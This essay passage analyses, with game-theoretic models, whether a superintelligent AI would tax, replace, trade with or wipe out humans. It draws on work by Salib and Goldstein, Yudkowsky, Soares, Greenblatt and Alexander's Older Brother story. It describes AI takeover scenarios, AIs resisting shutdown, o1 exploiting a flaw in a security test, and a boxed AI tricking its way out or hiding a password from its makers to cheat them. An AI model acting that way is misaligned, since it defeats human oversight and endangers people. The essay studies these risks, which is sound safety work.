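When the machines are poor, an AI can be patient enough not to rob people but not patient enough to replace them. The range of patience for which this is true shrinks as the machines improve, and disappears once they produce as much as people do. Thompson expects a very patient AI, which would be outside this range almost from the start. With a δ of 0.95, the AI replaces people once *r* passes about 0.53.

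The AI could put off replacing people with machines by raising its tax. If people can live and work on a tenth of what they produce, the AI can take the other nine-tenths, and machines have to yield more than that before replacement is worth considering. People would survive longer, but at bare subsistence.

Thompson comes closest to answering this in a footnote on comparative advantage, where he argues that the AI would do better to use its processing power for interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines than for making zinc. But simple machines could run a zinc mine with little of the AI's attention, and the footnote doesn't cover the land and electricity that people use.

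Leaving also becomes less useful. People who flee take their labour with them but not the land, and a rival with good machines has no reason to compete for that labour.

### When people refuse to produce

In the worst case Thompson considers, the AI has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have insecure claims on the same zinc. With no future income to protect, it has no reason to tax people rather than rob them. Thompson takes a possible solution from the economist Peter Leeson, who in 2007 modelled trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. The weaker side can keep nothing worth stealing and trade with the bandits on credit.

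In the model, people move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI takes all of it, so they make only enough to live on. The AI can then steal what they have, ignore them and use its resources elsewhere, or pay them now for zinc that they will make later. Suppose stealing is worth 1 to the AI, ignoring people is worth 6, and buying zinc is worth 10. The AI has to wait for the zinc, so it multiplies the 10 by a discount factor β. It pays in advance if β is at least 0.6, and otherwise leaves people alone at subsistence. People deliver the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what they have.

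People do better here than under a patient ruler. By Thompson's own payoffs, they get the full benefit of a sale, whereas people who pay the AI's tax get nothing in return. Yet he describes their position as getting worse with each protection he removes.

The arrangement helps people only if the AI can't take back its payment after they deliver. It couldn't take back food they had eaten or a vaccine they had been given, but it could take back money or machines. In the model, the AI also has no way to force people to work.

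Replacement is a problem here as well. Refusing to produce deters robbery by leaving nothing to steal, but the land may still be worth taking. If β is 0.9, buying on credit is worth 9 to the AI. It will get rid of people instead if machines on their land would be worth more than 9 after the cost of installing them, and people can't lower the machines' value by working less. An AI that expects to lose the land to rivals soon might not recover the cost of the machines. That gives people some protection, but it comes from the AI's rivals rather than from the refusal to work.

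The worst outcome in Thompson's model is complete theft, since the model gives the AI no way to wipe people out. He says this outcome requires that there is no credible punishment, that people cannot escape and that the AI is short-sighted. If good machines can replace people cheaply, people could lose everything even to a far-sighted AI. Of the protections in the model, only punishment would still work, because an AI that fears it has a reason to leave even unproductive people alone.

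### Property and contracts for AIs

People can punish an AI only until it becomes too strong for them. Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property and contract rights, developed with the law professor Peter Salib, is meant for that period. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that AIs should also be able to sue for damages. Corporations already have all these rights.

The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. An owner has good reason to shut down or retrain an AI that shares only 40 per cent of the owner's goals if a replacement would share 80 per cent. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to attack it first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each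 gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have had if neither had attacked.

The obvious remedies fail in this game. Threatening an AI with punishment achieves little if it already expects people to shut it down, because it has nothing more to lose. A right not to be shut down mostly benefits AIs and leaves people worse off, so AIs can't rely on people to keep respecting it. A contract not to fight couldn't be enforced after a successful attack, because there would be no court left and perhaps nobody to bring a case.

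Salib and Goldstein put their hopes in ordinary deals, such as an AI inventing a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both keep their word and 1 if neither does. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Without courts, both would cheat. If the victim can sue, the cheater gets only 2, so both keep their word.

An agent can repeat deals but not a successful attack, so deals with a payoff of 3 each can add up to more than the attack's 5,000. If later deals counted as much as earlier ones, 1,667 of them would be enough, even if peace brought nothing else. With a discount factor of 0.99, one deal per period is worth only 300 in total, so it would take 17 deals per period to exceed the value of the attack. That isn't many for an economy in which AIs and people could make billions of agreements.

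Trade makes peace more attractive but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a side that expects an attack should still attack. They think granting rights would help with this too, because it would show AIs that people intend to cooperate. In a forum post with the same title as their paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Matthew Barnett (2024) wrote that the proposal matched many of his own thoughts about governing AI.

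### Where the incentive to trade runs out

Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." But they don't think every superintelligence would be in this position. The AI would need weapons that worked before people could respond, or even destroy their own resources out of spite, and it would also need to have no use for human labour.

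Trade can also fail with a weaker AI if it is short of something that people need to stay alive. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every job. If it is short of computer chips, it might still pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need advanced chips to live. If it is short of energy, it will do the maintenance itself, take over the world's power stations and leave people to starve, which is the replacement problem with electricity as the scarce resource instead of land.

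They reply that comparative advantage persists as an AI grows more capable, as long as the AI is short of something people don't use and always has a valuable use for more of it. Greater capability might even make an AI safer, because one that learned to build fusion reactors could stop being short of energy.

This is a fair point about the near future, but it's less convincing in the long run. Making and running chips takes energy, land and materials, so an AI that wants ever more chips will want ever more of those too. An AI with a linear goal, like the search for primes, would use all the energy that fusion gave it. And it could presumably build server-maintenance robots that didn't need its best chips.

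Salib and Goldstein also want to stop AIs from becoming that powerful. The law could attach duties to an AI's rights, such as not improving itself without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. Fines would work on an AI that owned property, because it would have something to lose. They would have to be large, because a violation that does no harm now might help an AI to escape control later. People could also make an attack less attractive, with an off-switch that worked only some of the time or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over.

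AIs could use the wealth they gain from having rights to become too strong for those rights to restrain them. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could then make things worse, since people would have given up an early war they might have won for a later one they couldn't win. They still expect rights to reduce the danger overall, but this depends heavily on their view that war is almost certain if AIs have no rights.

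Suppose people would lose an early war half the time, and that granting AIs rights would prevent that war but leave a 30 per cent chance of an unbeatable AI taking over later. If the early war is otherwise certain, rights reduce the risk of defeat from 50 to 30 per cent. If the chance of an early war is only 40 per cent, rights increase the risk from 20 to 30 per cent.

Some people who favour property rights for AIs think the law could protect humans even after AIs had nothing to fear from them. AIs would need a stable legal system to deal with one another, and robbing people would weaken it. Each AI would also have a reason not to set a precedent for robbing the obsolete, since it would become obsolete itself once better ones arrived. The replacement objection doesn't apply to this argument, which doesn't rely on human labour being worth anything. But the argument requires many AIs, none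 able to overpower the rest, and they would have to count people as members of the same legal order. European settlers in North America, for example, upheld property law among themselves while they took land from the people who already lived there.

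## Would an agent that needs nothing from others leave them anything?

So far a strong agent has usually had some reason to hold back, such as workers it couldn't replace, rivals, or courts. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) removes all of these and models a society that runs on force alone, to compare it with a market.

### Who keeps anything in the jungle?

The agents in the jungle are ranked by strength, and they all know the ranking. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one holds without any loss to itself. Nobody forms alliances or has property rights. The jungle is stable once no agent wants what a weaker agent has.

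The agents reach that outcome if they choose in order of strength, each from whatever the stronger ones have left. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) gives the example of a pie of which each agent has an ideal share and wants no more. If four agents, from strongest to weakest, want 50, 30, 40 and 10 per cent, the first two get what they want, the third gets the remaining 20 per cent, and the fourth gets nothing, although it wanted the least.

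In Piccione and Rubinstein's model, weaker agents get something only because each agent can consume only so much. Without that limit, they note, the strongest would get everything and the model would be uninteresting. They think the assumption is reasonable for basic needs, since there are physical limits to what people can consume. They accept that people may want ever more wealth, but attribute this to things like status and influence, which their model leaves out. A paperclip maximiser has a linear goal and no such limit, so it would take everything, however much there was.

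Economists would still call that outcome efficient, because nobody else could gain unless the maximiser lost.

Even a limited appetite may not protect the weak. In Piccione and Rubinstein's version of the model with production, the strongest agent doesn't decide how goods are made, but Piccione points out that if it did, it might not choose the method that is best for everyone else. For example, an agent that wants only 10 units of energy might be able to get them with equal effort by putting solar panels in an empty desert or by damming a valley where people live. If it doesn't care about the people, it has no reason to prefer the desert.

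The limits could also represent how much an agent can protect rather than how much it can consume. For example, an AI that has just escaped human control might leave most of the world alone because it can't yet guard more than a few data centres, but that limit would rise as the AI grew.

### Would a superintelligence ever have enough?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) argues that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. If a company's AI ran off to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that can cure cancer, and he thinks training an AI on harder and harder problems makes it more tenacious.

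His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In one security test, it had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test's setup, used the flaw to start the program, and made the program output the secret o1 was supposed to steal.

He also thinks limited appetites are fragile. Even a lazy agent might build a tireless servant, because that could be the easiest way to get what it wants. And a goal with many parts is unlimited if any one of them is. Suppose a single star system satisfies 99 of an agent's 100 wants, and the last is a very faint wish for more paperclips. Only that wish then affects what the agent does with a second star system, so it turns that system into paperclips.

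One reader objected to the essay's comparison with chess programs, in which Yudkowsky wrote that a strong program fights for every pawn and that one which sometimes let you have a pawn would be harder to build. But some game-playing programs don't pursue every gain. KataGo, a Go program, will pass when it estimates another move would hardly change its chance of winning, and researchers have exploited this habit to beat it.

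KataGo can ease off because its goal saturates, meaning it has very little left to gain once a win is almost certain. A program that tried to win by as many points as possible would have no such reason to ease off. So the objection shows that training can produce a saturating goal, but not that training a superintelligence would.

### The price of a little sunlight

Some people who want AI to advance as fast as possible argue that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for Earth. In response, Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight an AI would give up if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) but left a gap so that light could still reach Earth. Earth has a radius of about 6,400 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts (6,400 / 300,000,000)², or about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the Sun's light.

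Yudkowsky puts the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but that is no reason to expect him to do it.

If the agent only had to keep people alive, it would give up even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity controls about 12 trillion watts (Ord 2021, *The Edges of Our Universe*).

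| What the agent gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| The power that humanity controls now | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | half a cent |
| The power that human bodies run on | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.03 cents |

A superintelligent agent would give up little by leaving Earth its sunlight, but Yudkowsky thinks this undermines the argument that it would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. An agent that cared about people wouldn't need a large solar system to look after them, because a small part of the light that falls on Earth would be enough. An agent that didn't care would do slightly better by taking Earth's sunlight too.

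### The price of a late start

The sunlight a superintelligence leaves for people may be the smaller part of what it gives up. A new superintelligence would probably start on Earth, where the factories and power stations are, and build its first mines and launch sites here too. If it has to leave room for people, it may take longer to get into space, and that delay means a permanent loss.

Because the universe is expanding faster and faster, galaxies are steadily passing out of reach, even for a ship travelling at the speed of light. Ord, a philosopher, calculates that we could still affect about 20 billion of them. They lie within a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year per year. The sphere therefore loses roughly one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies.

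Ord himself concludes that there is little reason to hurry. In *The precipice* (2020) he had already argued that delay should be judged by the relative loss, which is tiny. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it raised a civilisation's chance of success by more than one part in 5 billion. His figures assume that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

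A paperclip maximiser, though, has to weigh any delay in leaving against what it would gain from Earth. The sunlight that reaches Earth is only about 5 × 10⁻³⁰ of the power that Ord estimates for the whole affectable universe. A one-second delay loses about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ of everything within reach, roughly a trillion times as much. An agent with a linear goal would therefore give up Earth's sunlight forever to leave a second earlier.

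The faster the agent's industry grows, the less sparing people would delay it, as long as sparing them doesn't slow that growth. Suppose its industry doubles every year until its first ships leave. If the agent starts with half of Earth's resources instead of all of them, it is always one doubling behind, so its ships leave a year late and it loses one part in 5 billion. If its industry doubles every month, it loses only a month, or one part in 60 billion.

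Leaving people a habitable Earth might interfere with the agent's plans. Industry produces waste heat, and if the agent's machines on Earth used as much power as the planet gets from the Sun, most of the surface would become too hot for people. To avoid this, the agent would have to limit its growth on Earth and move its industry into space sooner than it otherwise would.

### What people need, and what they could destroy

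Optimists sometimes suggest that people could live well on a tiny share of an AI's resources, such as 0.01 per cent. Once the agent has the whole Sun, that share would be about 200,000 times the sunlight that Earth gets now. But while the agent has only Earth, eight billion people would have to share about 15,000 square kilometres of land, slightly more than the area of Northern Ireland.

Bangladesh, the most densely populated large country, has about 1,300 people per square kilometre. If everyone alive lived at that density, they would take up between 4 and 5 per cent of the world's land. They would also need farmland, and farming now uses about a third of all land. Better methods could reduce that share, but probably not within the first few years, when the agent would want the land most.

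People therefore need the most from the agent when it can least spare it. A promise of riches later would help only those who survived until then, and the agent would have as little reason to keep that promise as the rising side has in Powell's model.

In the bargaining model, an agent that gains nothing from dealing with people will leave them no more than it would lose by getting rid of them. People could inflict losses by resisting or by destroying things the agent wants. Resistance might achieve little against an agent that could release a pathogen or ruin the harvest. Sabotage is more promising, but the agent would leave people everything they need to live only if they could threaten to destroy things worth at least as much to it. It isn't clear that they could do that much damage, even with every nuclear weapon on Earth, to an agent that had already spread beyond their reach.

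A reasonable reply in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay is that the losses people could inflict on the agent only have to exceed what it would gain by killing them, which may be very little. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, for example, but it would lose more than it gained.

This argument would be strong if the agent only wanted the atoms in human bodies. All living people together weigh less than a ten-trillionth as much as the Earth, and there is plenty of other carbon. But the agent would also gain the land and power that people use, which could let it reach more stars. The defenders of Yudkowsky's view also expect it to have technology that kills everyone at once, before anyone can fight back. With that technology, it would have almost nothing to lose by attacking. The argument is stronger for a slower transition, in which other AIs and better defences exist by the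 time anyone can build such weapons.

### Would it care just enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent will refuse to give up even a little for others if it gets nothing in return. Soares says, roughly, that a star system is easier to get from a paperclip maximiser than a galaxy is, but that the maximiser could still make a great many paperclips from a star system.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that nobody will get half the universe this way. But he thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend at least a tiny share of its resources, between a millionth and a trillionth, on what living people want. It might do so because it cares slightly about them, or as part of a trade, perhaps with simulators or other worlds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has also argued that AIs might care a little about us. He points out that humans, the most intelligent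 agents we know of, show some such kindness.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to about the resources needed to keep humanity alive. Yudkowsky agrees that an AI that cared about humanity could easily spare them. But he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI care, and Soares expects that to be about as hard as the whole problem of alignment. Greenblatt and Christiano think an AI might end up caring a little even if no one has solved that problem.

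The range from a millionth to a trillionth is wide enough to matter. By Ord's figures, a year's delay costs one part in 5 billion, so an agent that wants to reach as much of the universe as possible could pay for these delays:

| Share it would spend on people | Longest delay it would accept for them |
|---|---|
| A millionth | 5,000 years |
| A billionth | 5 years |
| A trillionth | less than 2 days |

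An agent whose concern for humanity was at the top of the range could wait for people to move somewhere comfortable, or build around them. An agent at the bottom would still care enough to give up many times Earth's sunlight once it had spread through space, but not enough to wait while eight billion people got out of its way. A faint concern for humanity might therefore leave a planet's worth of resources for very few survivors.

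Greenblatt similarly warns that even an AI willing to devote some resources to people might kill a huge number of them while taking over, because they fought it or because it was racing other misaligned AIs. If a paperclip maximiser devoted only a tiny share of its resources to people, he thinks it reasonably likely that hundreds of millions would die in the conflict. The AI might then round up most of the survivors and let them choose between being frozen and being killed.

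A small budget could also go to someone else. Arnault gives money away, around $100 million in total according to one commenter, but you are unlikely to receive $77 of it. Yudkowsky calculates that Arnault would run out of money before he had spent $77 on each of three billion random things, and there are far more possible things than that. Another commenter imagined a future AI explaining that it has many earlier generations of AI to look after, each with at least as good a claim to a planet as ours.

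However, there are reasons an AI might care about humanity in particular. We would already be there, and we would have built the AI or at least its ancestors. It would have to do something about us, whereas it would never need to consider most other uses for its resources. If training on human writing leaves an AI with faint concerns of any kind, they are likely to include concern for people. This seems a better argument than comparing the AI to a rich man, and it makes slight caring plausible, though nobody has shown that it is likely.

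The AI might also care about something close to human welfare that we wouldn't recognise as good for us. It could prefer happy people to unhappy ones and find that the happy person requiring the fewest resources was a small circuit copied from part of a brain. It could keep us as pets. Or it could decide that computer simulations of people provided everything it valued about humanity while using far fewer resources than a planet. Some of these outcomes might be tolerable, and a few might even be good, but none requires the AI to leave the Earth alone.

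### Selling people to aliens

Soares thinks that even if the agent neither needs people nor cares about them, someone else in the universe might pay for them. An AI that was about to kill everyone might first scan their brains and store the scans, in case it later met aliens who wanted them. A kind civilisation might trade something the AI wants, such as paperclips, for the scans and give the people a small part of its territory to live in. Yudkowsky has also mentioned the possibility that an AI could store humans and sell them a billion years later.

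The AI would be trading with the aliens here, since it would keep the scans only to exchange them for paperclips. Soares doesn't count this as humanity trading with the AI, because people would neither offer nor agree to anything. They would have lost everything in their part of the universe and would depend on the aliens' compassion and competence.

Selling scans of human minds to aliens would be good for the people scanned only if the buyers had the right motives. Unkind aliens might want human minds too, and the AI would sell to whoever paid the most, without giving the scanned people a say.

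Storing scans of people would also take far less from the AI than leaving them alive on Earth. If each year of delay loses the AI about three galaxies, buyers who wanted it to spare living people would have to offer about three galaxies more for each such year than they would for scans, and the AI would have to discount that offer by the chance of ever meeting them. Some buyers might offer more for living people, for instance if they thought a revived scan was only a copy and the original person had died. But they would have to care a great deal about this difference, and the AI would have to guess that they did before meeting any of them.

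The AI might also care about aliens as future partners who would judge it by how it had treated its makers. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter asked whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. On this view, an AI could use few of its resources to spare humanity and thereby show that it can be trusted.

Even a tiny expected gain could make sparing people worthwhile. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that sparing them would lead to better deals later, and that those deals would be worth a thousandth of everything the AI could otherwise reach. The expected gain is one part in a billion, enough to justify a five-year delay. But an equally small chance of something else going wrong, such as the survivors building a rival AI, could easily outweigh that gain.

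Soares doubts that aliens would hold our deaths against the AI. People who build an AI without being able to tell how it will treat them have not made a bargain with it. If it then takes everything, other superintelligences learn that it exploits those who can't predict it, but they don't learn that it would break an agreement with someone who can. An alien civilisation might still be warier of such an AI if it feared becoming as helpless as we were. But weaker civilisations have the most reason to fear this, and they would generally have less to offer the AI in return for good behaviour.

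## How would being predicted by a more powerful agent change its choice?

A stronger agent could offer an AI more for good behaviour than a weaker one. It might also be able to predict the AI's behaviour, for instance by running a copy of the AI's program. It could then reward restraint before the AI had shown any, or without the two ever meeting. The standard model of a predicted choice is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

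### Newcomb's problem

A player faces two boxes and may take both or only the second. The first is transparent and contains $1,000. The second is opaque and contains $1 million if a predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is usually right, and it made its forecast before the player arrived.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) presents Newcomb's problem as a conflict between two principles. Dominance favours taking both boxes, because the second box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque one contains. Maximising expected utility seems to favour taking only the opaque box, because people who do that usually find $1 million in it.

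Suppose the predictor is right with probability *a*, whichever choice the player makes. Someone who takes one box expects *a* × $1,000,000. Someone who takes both expects $1,000 + (1 − *a*) × $1,000,000. The first sum is larger when 2*a* is more than 1.001, so taking one box has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. If it is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000.

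The threshold is this low only because $1 million is so much larger than $1,000. If the opaque box held at most $1,001, the predictor would have to be right more than 99.95 per cent of the time.

### When restraint pays

The same calculation works for an agent deciding whether to leave others alone. Let restraint cost the agent *c*, and let the predictor's reward be worth *b* to it. The agent gets the reward with probability q₁ if it holds back and q₀ if it doesn't. Holding back is worth q₁*b* − *c* and taking is worth q₀*b*, so restraint pays when

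(q₁ − q₀)*b* > *c*.

In Newcomb's problem, *b* is $1,000,000, *c* is $1,000, q₁ is *a* and q₀ is 1 − *a*, which gives the 50.05 per cent threshold again.

An AI that could spare one inhabited star system in the hope of getting 500 systems' worth of paperclips elsewhere would have reason to do so only if sparing it raised the chance of reward by more than 0.002 (q₁ − q₀ > 0.002). A predictor that rewarded 60 per cent of restrained agents and 59 per cent of the others would meet that threshold. One that rewarded 99 per cent of all agents regardless of their behaviour would give the AI no reason to spare anyone. Soares makes this point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which somebody has filled the boxes without predicting anything, so an agent that follows logical decision theory takes both.

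### Which agents would accept this reasoning?

The agent's choice depends on what q₁ and q₀ mean. For a causal agent they are equal, because its choice can't change a forecast the predictor has already made, so the agent takes what it wants.

An evidential decision theorist reads q₁ as the probability of a reward given that it held back, so it accepts the argument whenever restraint is positively correlated with reward. A logical decision theorist accepts it when the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, for example because the predictor ran or analysed that procedure.

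Evidential and logical decision theory can recommend different choices. In a standard example, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Simple evidential reasoning advises against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and logical decision theory both permit it. Similarly, plentiful matter in some regions of space might make the AIs there more restrained and their neighbours richer. A simple evidential agent might spare people because its restraint would be evidence that its neighbours are rich. A logical agent would not spare them for this reason, because its neighbours' wealth doesn't depend on how it decides. Some defenders of evidential decision theory deny that it advises against smoking, since an agent that knows its own inclinations learns nothing more about its genes by acting on them.

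In Newcomb problems, people who take one box often ask those who take two why they aren't rich. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, accepts that evidential decision theorists, who take one box, tend to end up far richer in these problems. But he denies that this vindicates their theory, because their success doesn't generalise to other problems.

A causal agent can end up acting the same way if it has time to prepare. Suppose it learns on Monday that a predictor will examine it on Wednesday and offer it the boxes on Friday. If it rewrites itself on Tuesday to take only one box, the rewriting causes the predictor to put in the million. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the rewriting, even though it would recommend taking both boxes on Friday. Yudkowsky has pointed out that the resulting agent would be an odd hybrid that takes one box from any predictor that examined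 it after Tuesday and both boxes from any that examined it earlier.

If a stronger agent made its forecast a billion years ago by studying the kind of planet a new superintelligence came from, no commitment the superintelligence makes now can affect that forecast. A causal agent would hold back only to influence predictors that had yet to examine it, or if it suspected that it was a simulation the predictor was running. This second possibility becomes important when the predictor is a successful humanity.

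### Why would a stronger agent pay?

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has no stated reason to give away a million dollars. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) notes that the literature on the problem generally treats the predictor's behaviour as fixed. A superintelligent predictor with its own goals would want something in return, and would trade only if it couldn't get the same thing more easily by force. For example, if it wanted people on some planet to survive and could reach that planet, it could overpower the weaker agent and protect them itself.

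To have a reason to trade, the stronger agent must therefore want something that only the weaker agent controls. For example, the planet might be somewhere the stronger agent can never reach, either because the universe is expanding or because the planet is in another possible world. Or the stronger agent might be on its way but a million years too late, so that the weaker agent alone decides whether anyone is still alive when it arrives.

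A predictor has reason to offer a reward only if it gains more from the offer than it gives up. Suppose it values each spared planet at 10 and gives up 5 with each reward. Its forecasts are right 90 per cent of the time, and its offer raises the share of agents that spare a planet from zero to 80 per cent. It then gains an average of 8 per agent. Out of every hundred agents, it rewards 72 of the 80 that spare a planet and, by mistake, 2 of the other 20, so it gives up an average of 3.7 per agent. But if half of the agents would have spared a planet anyway, the predictor gains only 3 from the offer and still gives up 3.7. An agent known to be kind might therefore get no reward, because it would spare the planet without one.

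Timing is also a problem. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor fills the boxes before the other agent chooses. If the weaker agent instead has to spare a planet now and wait a million years for the reward, it has to predict that the stronger agent will still give the reward once it has what it wanted. Powell found the same problem with promises between states, and it is presumably harder here because a mind stronger than one's own is harder to predict.

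### The Demiurge's older brother

Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* imagines how a weaker agent might negotiate with a stronger one. A superintelligence called 9-tsiak wakes up when the universe is already 12.8 billion years old, so it is very unlikely to be the first of its kind. It assumes that any rival even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead, so it decides to negotiate its surrender in advance. It builds a model of the oldest superintelligence and threatens to ruin whole regions of space unless it can keep some territory.

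The model, which calls itself Older Brother, replies that it is frightened too. It really is the oldest, but when it first woke up it had the same evidence as 9-tsiak and also concluded that something older was probably out there. It therefore wants a rule that protects whoever turns out to be weaker. Under this rule, the stronger party will help the weaker one achieve its goals when this isn't too inconvenient, either by merging their goals or by leaving the weaker one alone in its own star system.

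Older Brother also asks 9-tsiak to spare every species that might one day build a superintelligence, because it could never have existed if someone had wiped out the biological species that built it. It promises to destroy any superintelligence that would not have spared them. 9-tsiak agrees to send no probes or signals to those species' planets and to hide its engineering works from them. In 2114 a man asks Earth's own superintelligence why no aliens ever came. It says it was responsible, although it is only sixty years old.

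Older Brother defends its promise by citing the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case. A man is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take him to town only if she can tell that he will pay her once they arrive. Once in town, he would gain nothing by paying. But if he would refuse to pay for that reason, and the driver can tell, she will leave him in the desert.

The bargain in the story does not by itself increase what agents with linear goals can expect to get. Suppose two superintelligences are equally likely to be the stronger, and the stronger would give the weaker a share *s* of everything. Each then expects ½(1 − *s*) + ½*s*, which is one half whatever *s* is. Without the bargain, each has an even chance of getting everything, which is also worth one half. A reader of the story pointed out that a linear paperclip maximiser would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of a whole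 universe than be sure of half of one. Such agents gain from the bargain only if it spares them the losses of a war, or if they want different things and can trade.

Agents with saturating goals gain a great deal from swapping a gamble for a guaranteed share of the same expected size. For the earlier agent whose distance to full satisfaction halves with every 100 star systems, an even chance of getting 1,000 systems or nothing is worth about 0.5, where full satisfaction is worth 1. A guaranteed 500 systems are worth about 0.97.

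Another reader doubted that being a few days older would matter much. A new superintelligence might improve very quickly at first, but after that it can grow only as fast as it can reach new star systems. A three-day lead is then a lead of three light days, while neighbouring stars are usually light years apart. Having more stars nearby might matter more than having been created first.

### What if an agent knows it is the strongest?

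The rule works in the story because even the oldest superintelligence doesn't know that it is the oldest. Suppose instead that ten superintelligences all know their order of strength. Nobody can reward or punish the strongest, so it takes what it likes. The second knows it can't get better treatment from the strongest by sparing the third, so it has no reason to do so. The same reasoning applies down the list, so each superintelligence takes what it likes from the weaker ones, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle.

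Uncertainty about rank prevents this collapse only while the agent is uncertain enough. Suppose an agent must give up one star system to spare a young civilisation, and being spared by a stronger agent would be worth 100 star systems. The agent holds back as long as it thinks there is more than a 1 per cent chance that a stronger agent exists and will treat it by the same rule. A new superintelligence might put that chance much higher. After exploring for a billion years without meeting anyone, it might put the chance below 1 per cent and stop holding back, just when it had become powerful enough to do the most damage. In Alexander's story, seeing no other agents is poor evidence that none exist, because the older ones hide from young civilisations, but this explanation becomes less plausible as the agent travels further.

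An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it knew its rank, so it might keep to the rule even after learning that it was the strongest. The story needs something like this for its second bargain, because 9-tsiak already exists and sparing other species cannot help to bring it into existence. One reader thought a sensible AI would therefore make peace with any other AIs it met and conquer every species that hadn't yet built one, to have fewer competitors. Another suggested killing off all younger rivals and their makers. This is risky because there may be an older agent whose light hasn't arrived yet.

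Enforcement is another weakness. Older Brother promises to destroy superintelligences that break the rule, but an agent that has taken over every young civilisation in its path may have more resources than one that left them alone, and so could win the war meant to punish it.

How much a weaker superintelligence can demand also depends on its weapons. If it can destroy 99 per cent of a rival's star systems with little sacrifice, it might get nearly half of everything. If it can destroy only its own systems, it gets much less, and if it can't do that quickly, the stronger agent can take them. People who chose not to build such weapons could rely only on the rule.

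The largest assumption is that the Older Brother 9-tsiak imagines behaves like a real one. 9-tsiak knows nothing about any actual older superintelligence, so it has built a generic one. Its model may be good enough if superintelligences with different goals and designs all reason to the same rule, but otherwise 9-tsiak has negotiated only with an agent it imagined.

### Can people hold an AI to a bargain?

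People might at one point be in the predictor's position. Suppose they have built a paperclip maximiser that is still locked in a box. They could offer to release it if it would later give them half the universe. The AI gets nothing while it stays in the box, so both sides seem to gain from the deal.

Soares thinks the AI would be far more likely to trick its way out, but he argues that the bargain fails even if it can't. Suppose people demand a share *s* of the universe. If the AI would keep its promise, they release it with probability q₁ and it ends up with 1 − *s*. If it would break its promise, they release it with probability q₀ and it gets everything. Keeping the promise is better for the AI only if q₁(1 − *s*) > q₀. (This differs slightly from the earlier condition because the AI gives up the share only if it gets out.) If people demand half, they must be more than twice as likely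 to release an honest AI as a treacherous one.

People who can't read the AI's mind will not be able to make its release depend on whether it is honest. They might look at the code, guess that they have a 50 per cent chance of getting half the universe, and decide that an expected quarter is better than what the next laboratory's AI would give them. They would then release the AI whether it was honest or treacherous, so q₁ equals q₀. Later the AI will see that its makers were guessing and keep everything.

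An honest AI would want people to be able to read its mind, but a treacherous one would want to appear readable, and has more to gain from doing so. An AI could also be readable to some agents and not to others. In Soares's example, the AI hides a password, "potato", in a part of its mind too obscure for people to understand. An alien superintelligence finds the password and sees that the AI will cooperate with anyone clever enough to find it, so the AI can cheat its makers and still trade with the alien.

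Someone who could read an AI well enough to check such a promise could probably build an aligned AI instead, and wouldn't need the bargain. This seems true of most such schemes, although checking a mind that someone else designed to be easy to read might be easier than designing an aligned one.

Competition between laboratories makes matters worse for people. Suppose one laboratory will release its paperclip AI only in return for half the universe, and a rival is about to release an AI that wants staples, with no conditions. The paperclip AI could refuse the offer and stay in its box, expecting the staple AI to turn three-quarters of the universe into paperclips in return, which is more than the half it would get by accepting. The staple AI would keep a quarter instead of never getting out, and people would get nothing. This requires the two AIs to predict each other well, an ability the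 people lack.

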